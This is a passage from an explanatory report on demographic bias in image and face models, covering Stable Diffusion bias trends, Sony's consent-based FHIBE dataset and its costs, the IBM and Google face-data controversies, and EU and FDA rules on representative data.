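This doesn't prove that OpenAI's models became less diverse after 2025, because Balestrio used different prompts and a different way of judging race. The classifier may also have missed some diversity, since many of the people in Google's pictures had medium skin tones. Balestrio reached both models through the interfaces that software developers use, which may bypass fixes built into the companies' chat apps. If a fix works only in the app, people using other companies' products built on the same model may not benefit from it. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that DALL·E favoured women. They also noticed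 OpenAI changing their prompts, which they think may be the reason.

Stable Diffusion allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can still run the old versions. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) gave four generations of the model the same prompts for 20 occupations and made 2,000 pictures with each generation. The last column compares the share of women in the pictures with the share of women among American workers in those occupations.

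| Version, oldest first | Men | White people | Average shortfall of women, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77% | 57% | 27 |
| SD 2.1 | 77% | 57% | 28 |
| SDXL | 81% | 61% | 31 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70% | 62% | 20 |

Across four versions of Stable Diffusion, gender bias grew slightly worse before it improved, while the share of white people in the pictures never fell. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's improvement on gender was uneven across occupations. Women made up 55% of the social workers it depicted, up from 20–29% in the older versions and closer to the 82% among real American social workers. But men's share of the pilots rose from 80–88% to 98%. SDXL, one of the most popular versions, produced the most male-dominated pictures of the four.

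Gupta and Brown also used a classifier, but it agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures, so its mistakes probably don't explain differences this large. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) likewise found slightly less gender bias in Stable Diffusion 3 (0.73) than in SDXL (0.75), on a scale where 1 means only men.

A larger study, *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024 and found, more encouragingly, that general-purpose models were becoming "progressively less biased". But its prompts asked for 100 random objects, and its measures covered things like a tree appearing in a picture of an apple, so a model could improve on all of them and still draw only white people.

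Repeated release has therefore reduced some biases in image generators, but unevenly and sometimes only temporarily. Results were similarly mixed for speech recognition systems. The comparisons of image generators do not show whether successive language models have become less biased.

### What labs report and what they delay

In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI wrote that it planned to train its image models on more diverse examples "in the coming months". Readers can't check the result from OpenAI's next image cards, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), because neither includes a measure of the race or gender of the people the models draw.

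Both cards report in detail on sexual, violent and other prohibited images. The September card also compares the new models with the previous one. On prompts designed to produce prohibited images, the main new model let 1.1% through, down from 1.6% for its predecessor. OpenAI could publish the same kind of comparison for representation, as it did in 2025.

OpenAI came closest to delaying a release over unrepresentative data in May 2022, when it asked DALL·E 2's early users not to share realistic faces while it worked on biases from the training data, though it kept adding users. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people for much longer, but only after release, citing inaccurate images.

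## Collecting representative data first: cost, time, consent and legal duties

Developers who collect representative data before releasing anything rarely publish what it cost. Sony AI, Sony's research company, did so in November 2025 for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of photographs for testing image systems for bias. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) gives the budget, the number of images lost at each check and the gaps that remained.

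### How Sony built FHIBE

Alice Xiang, who led the project, called the problem a "catch-22" in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025). Developers who wanted to make their models fairer had to test them on photos that other people had collected unethically. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets that researchers had used to test for bias. The makers of only four mentioned getting consent from the people pictured, and seven of the datasets had since been withdrawn.

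Sony hired data companies to recruit people around the world. Each participant signed a consent form, sent in up to ten photos of themselves, old or new, and reported their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Other paid workers marked the outlines of faces, bodies and clothes. The people in the photos earned a median of 12 times the local minimum wage. They can withdraw their photos at any time and keep the money.

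Only 36% of the images that the data companies delivered reached the published dataset.

| Stage | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered by three data companies | | 28,703 |
| Poor quality or against the instructions | 6,868 | 21,835 |
| Problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 | 15,980 |
| Labelling errors, offensive content and similar | about 40 | about 15,940 |
| Signs that the sender was not the person pictured | 3,848 | about 12,090 |
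| Other removals before publication | about 1,770 | 10,318 |

Some of the last group were probably surplus, because Sony randomly dropped images from groups that had more than it needed.

Sony spent about $308,500 on the images, or $10.75 for each one it collected, including those it threw away. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total comes to about $74 per published image, or $383 for each of the 1,981 people in the dataset.

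Even this leaves out the salaries of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on FHIBE at least part-time. Suppose each spent a quarter of their time on it for two and a half years, and a year of one person's full-time work cost $150,000. (These figures are invented.) Salaries would then add about $2.3 million, bringing the cost per published image to about $300.

At such prices, few developers could collect a large training set this way. ImageNet's 14 million images would cost $150 million at $10.75 each. Filling a single gap is far cheaper. Excluding fixed costs, Sony spent about $156 for each person in its published dataset. At that price, finding the 400 missing people from group C in the invented example of groups A, B and C would cost about $62,000. Reaching the same number from group C while keeping the population's proportions would mean adding 40,000 people, at a cost of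 about $6.2 million. A rare group might cost more per person, since Sony's data companies offered higher pay to people who were hard to find.

Xiang and colleagues say the project took two to three years, while *FHIBE*, a short account by the team, gives a figure of over three. Finding people was apparently not the slowest part, since collection began in April 2023 and the latest photo dates from January 2024, almost two years before publication. Xiang told AIhub that the team had expected the work to be easier. The team's request was more complicated than anything the data companies had handled before, and Sony had to build much of its own system for checking their work.

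### The gaps that remained

Sony asked for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but didn't get them. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that older people and people with lighter skin are underrepresented. The images come from 81 countries or areas, with about 45% from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania. This makes FHIBE useful for testing systems on people whom older datasets neglected, but only 0.3% of the images come from low-income economies.

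Some of the gaps are side effects of protecting participants. People had to pass a short English test, because the consent forms and instructions were in English. Sony left out children, whose rights and privacy raise harder problems. It also excluded residents of mainland China and of the American states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Hutiri and Hoag don't explain the choice of states, but Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws specifically on biometric data such as face scans, so legal risk is a likely reason.

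Good pay may have caused another gap in the data. Older people were hard to recruit, so the data companies offered more for their photos, which gave others a reason to send in pictures of older strangers. The photos Sony removed as suspicious were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry.

Sony probably didn't catch every such photo. After its main checks, 2,017 people remained. The team searched harder for a random 400 of them and found 14 online, or 3.5%. At that rate, the same search would have found about 57 of the other 1,617. Some of these people may have posted their own photos, but Sony can't be certain that everyone in FHIBE agreed to be there.

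FHIBE's groups also become small when developers combine characteristics. Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. Participants contributed about six images each on average, so nine images may show only one or two people. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the groups on which models did best and worst, they considered only groups with at least ten people. Developers can therefore use FHIBE to find differences between broad groups, but most of its finest groups are too small to test.

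Developers may use FHIBE only to test for bias or to train methods of detecting and reducing it. Hutiri and Hoag also list systems that nobody may use it to test, including those for law enforcement and some high-risk systems for education, work and immigration. Participants may well not want to help improve such systems. But the rule prevents outsiders from using FHIBE to audit software like the British police's face search.

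Sony requires everyone who downloads FHIBE to register, which makes later corrections easier to deliver. When a participant withdraws, Sony removes their photos, replaces them with similar ones if it can, and emails users to tell them to delete the old version. Withdrawing doesn't change models or research that already used the photos, and Sony warned participants of this in the consent form.

### The biases that FHIBE revealed

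Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight image tasks. Overall, the models did best for people aged 18 to 29, those with lighter skin and those of Asian ancestry. They did worst for people aged 50 and over, those with darker skin and those of African ancestry. But the pattern varied. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did best on a group of women of African ancestry.

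The detailed labels helped the researchers work out why some groups did worse.

| Task | Group with worse results | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching two photos of one face | people who use "she" | their hairstyles vary more |
| Finding faces, with RetinaFace | people who use "he" | more of them are bald |
| Marking the parts of a face | older people | grey or white facial hair |

A developer who knew only that face matching worked less well for women might delay a release to collect more photos of women. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the model better at handling different hairstyles instead. A small, well-labelled test set can save a developer from waiting for the wrong data.

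Collecting representative data can also resolve contradictions between tests. Models that detect people in images did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset. The researchers traced much of the variation for one model to how much of the body was visible. In images showing most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone.

They also tested CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that connect pictures with words. CLIP tended to associate people of African or Asian ancestry with rural settings. BLIP-2 sometimes gave answers such as "drug dealer" or "prostitute" when asked what someone in a photo did for a living. When they worded the question as if the person had committed a crime, BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often for people with darker skin and for those of African or Asian ancestry.

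These results came more than four years after OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, and other developers had been building on it since then. Two of the three face-matching models in the study were trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, one of the withdrawn datasets. A benchmark that takes three years to make helps the next generation of models more than the models already in use.

FHIBE's photos may also be too easy for models. People who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand in the middle of the picture, near the camera. FHIBE scored 70 on a measure of visual variety. Three datasets collected without consent scored 86 to 151, and two earlier datasets collected with consent scored 29 to 42. Many models did better on FHIBE than on web photos, so a good score on it doesn't guarantee good results in ordinary use.

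### Interviews with 30 dataset makers

Most people who try to build fair datasets have much less money than Sony. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had each made at least one dataset that was fair by their own definition. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each and took place between November 2023 and March 2024. The researchers sorted the answers by theme.

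The sample is narrow. Of 204 people contacted, 95 never replied and 51 declined. Twenty-three of the 30 participants worked at universities, and 27 were in North America or Europe. Sony funded the study, and four of its authors also worked on FHIBE, so it isn't independent support for Sony's account. The study included only people who had already made a dataset, so it provides little evidence about projects that collapsed, which would be the best evidence of the risk that better data never arrives.

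Money was a problem at every stage, but some problems remained even when money was available. One interviewee struggled to find medical experts to label X-rays and other scans, even at $75 or $100 an hour. Another could easily find web photos from India, Japan and the United States but not from the Middle East or Africa. Collecting new photos from missing regions is also hard where few people have smartphones or internet access, so a project may have to supply phones and hire local staff.

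Some obstacles came from the methods researchers normally use to improve data. One interviewee described quality filters that removed African American and Hispanic American varieties of English as if they were mistakes. Others wanted labels from people with different backgrounds, but the usual practice of keeping the majority's answer discards the minority's. A team can spend years finding varied speakers and labellers, then lose that variety when it filters the data and combines the labels.

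The law added delay and uncertainty. One person spent two years downloading material by hand because the source didn't allow automatic copying. Another worked on a clinical dataset and then learned that French privacy law prevented its release. Some researchers stored only links to images to avoid infringing copyright, but links break over time, so a dataset that was balanced at first can become unbalanced.

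Several interviewees doubted that anyone would reward the work. One said that data is "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research". Another, who worked in industry, described clients who saw no reason to care about the last 1% of their customers if the system worked for the other 99%. One suspected that developers wouldn't train models on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Such doubts led some interviewees to make small test sets instead, as Sony did.

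### Faces from Flickr and from the street

Two companies tried to collect images of more diverse faces much faster. IBM released its dataset Diversity in Faces in January 2019, less than a year after *Gender Shades* named the company. The dataset had about a million face images from photos that people had posted on Flickr under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. IBM added estimates of age and gender, and measurements of the faces, such as the distances between features.

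That March, NBC News reported that people in the photos didn't know IBM was using their pictures. A Creative Commons licence gives permission from the photographer, who is often not the person in the picture. Xiang and colleagues call it a common mistake to think that such licences resolve privacy concerns. IBM offered to remove photos on request, but it hadn't published a list of them, so people couldn't easily find out whether they were included.

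Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of a person's face. In 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM under this law over a dataset meant to reduce bias in facial recognition, and then sued Amazon, Google and Microsoft for obtaining it. A federal court ruled for Amazon and Microsoft in 2022 because too little of what they did with the dataset had taken place in Illinois.

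Google paid people for face scans in 2019, but their consent was doubtful. The company wanted the face unlock feature on its upcoming Pixel 4 phone to work on all skin tones. Contract workers in several American cities gave people $5 gift cards in exchange for scans. In October, some of these workers told the New York Daily News that their managers had sent them to find people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta. They also said they had been told to hurry people through the consent form and present the scan as a game. Google suspended the collection and said it would investigate.

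Google was right to want those faces before launch. A phone that can't recognise its owner, or that unlocks for a stranger, is faulty, and the people missing from the data were the most likely to have these problems. But Google was collecting the faces only months before the phone went on sale, and the workers' account suggests that speed mattered more than whether people understood what they were agreeing to.

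### Left out, or included without consent

Developers can therefore harm people whom datasets neglect by leaving them out, because systems then make more mistakes about them, or by including them without asking. People included without being asked lose control over pictures of their own faces, and they may help to improve a tool that the police or an employer will use on them. Xiang and colleagues mention a related worry about "hypervisibility", in which efforts to fix a gap subject a marginalised group to still more data collection.

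Asking for consent avoids the second harm but makes the first harder to fix, because some people will refuse, and groups with good reason to distrust companies or the police may refuse more often. Consent can also be weak when people need the money. A homeless person may find it hard to turn down a $5 card, as may someone in a poor country offered 12 times the minimum wage, even though the photos will be public for years. Sony tried to reduce the pressure by telling the data companies not to reward participants for recruiting others or coach them through signing up. It also warned participants that strangers might misuse their photos, for example to make deepfakes.

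The case for waiting is stronger for consent than for coverage. A developer can often correct a high error rate later with more data, but in practice it can't find a million strangers from Flickr to ask their permission, and by then the models trained on their photos will already exist. Xiang told AIhub that "there's no patching you can do" afterwards for a lack of consent or payment.

A developer can lessen the conflict by seeking consent first for a test set, which needs far fewer people than a training set. FHIBE shows that this is possible for about 2,000 people, but nobody has shown it at the scale needed to train today's largest image models. Even when people are added quickly, biased labels can cancel the benefit of including their group.

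### The European duty to use representative data

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to have suitable data before putting those systems on the market. These include many systems used in hiring, credit, education, policing and border control, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Most image generators and dictation programs are not classed as high-risk.

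Article 10 requires the data for training and testing these systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose. Developers must take account of the people and places the system is for, check for biases that could cause harm or illegal discrimination, and identify gaps in the data and ways to address them.

The Act ties the duty to the system's purpose and doesn't require equal numbers from each group or equal error rates. So a developer could probably satisfy it by offering a breast cancer tool to women only, as the Cambridge researchers did. It would be much harder to justify selling a skin cancer app to everyone after training it almost entirely on light skin.

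The rules for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation did not change the requirement for sufficiently representative data.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards developers are supposed to follow were unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for the Act, on how companies manage quality. Developers still have no official standard for deciding whether data is "sufficiently representative".

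In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real", because the EU mainly gave itself more time. That description of the changes is largely right for representative data, since developers will face the same duty 12 to 16 months later.

The new dates also give a company with poor data a reason to launch before December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its developer significantly changes its design, and the developer can go on selling new copies of the same model. The company may also have a reason not to fix the system afterwards, because it is unclear under the regulation whether retraining on better data counts as a significant change. The exemption is narrower for systems meant for public authorities,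 which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The 2026 regulation made it easier to look for bias. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as a person's ethnicity or health, which developers may need in order to measure errors by group. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. Since July 2026 the exception has also covered organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. Anyone relying on it must show that no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must also keep the sensitive data secure, not pass it to anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

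These conditions protect people who haven't consented, but they limit what the exception can achieve. A company can't use the exception to share a test set with outside auditors. If the company deletes the data after correcting a bias, it will need new data to check whether the bias returns in the next version of the system. A shared benchmark that lasts for years still needs something like Sony's consent forms.

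### Approving corrections in advance

American rules for medical AI let a company plan corrections to a model before releasing it. Normally, a company that significantly changes an authorised medical device must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it sells the new version. Retraining a model on more representative data could require a new application, which gives the company a reason to keep the old model unchanged. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such changes in advance, and two years later the agency issued final guidance for AI devices.

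The company submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for the device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for collecting new data, retraining the model, testing it and introducing the update, including the results the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will control the risks.

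If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the protocol. Any other significant change needs a normal review.

Imagine a company with a skin cancer app that works well on light skin but that it has barely tested on dark skin. It could apply to sell the app for light skin only, with a plan to extend it. The plan might require 2,000 new images of dark skin with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, a separate test set, and a minimum share of cancers that the retrained app must detect in each group. If the new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. (The case and its numbers are invented, and the FDA might not accept such a plan. But its guidance does mention retraining a device on a larger dataset for a particular subgroup as something a plan might cover.)

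The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. If the developer described a change in its original assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification and doesn't require a new assessment.

Such a plan removes one obstacle to repairs, but it doesn't oblige the company to make them. Regulators could make authorisation depend on a deadline, in line with Vandersluis and Savulescu's demand for a timely plan. The deadline may have to be short if the first version is available to everyone, including the people it serves badly.
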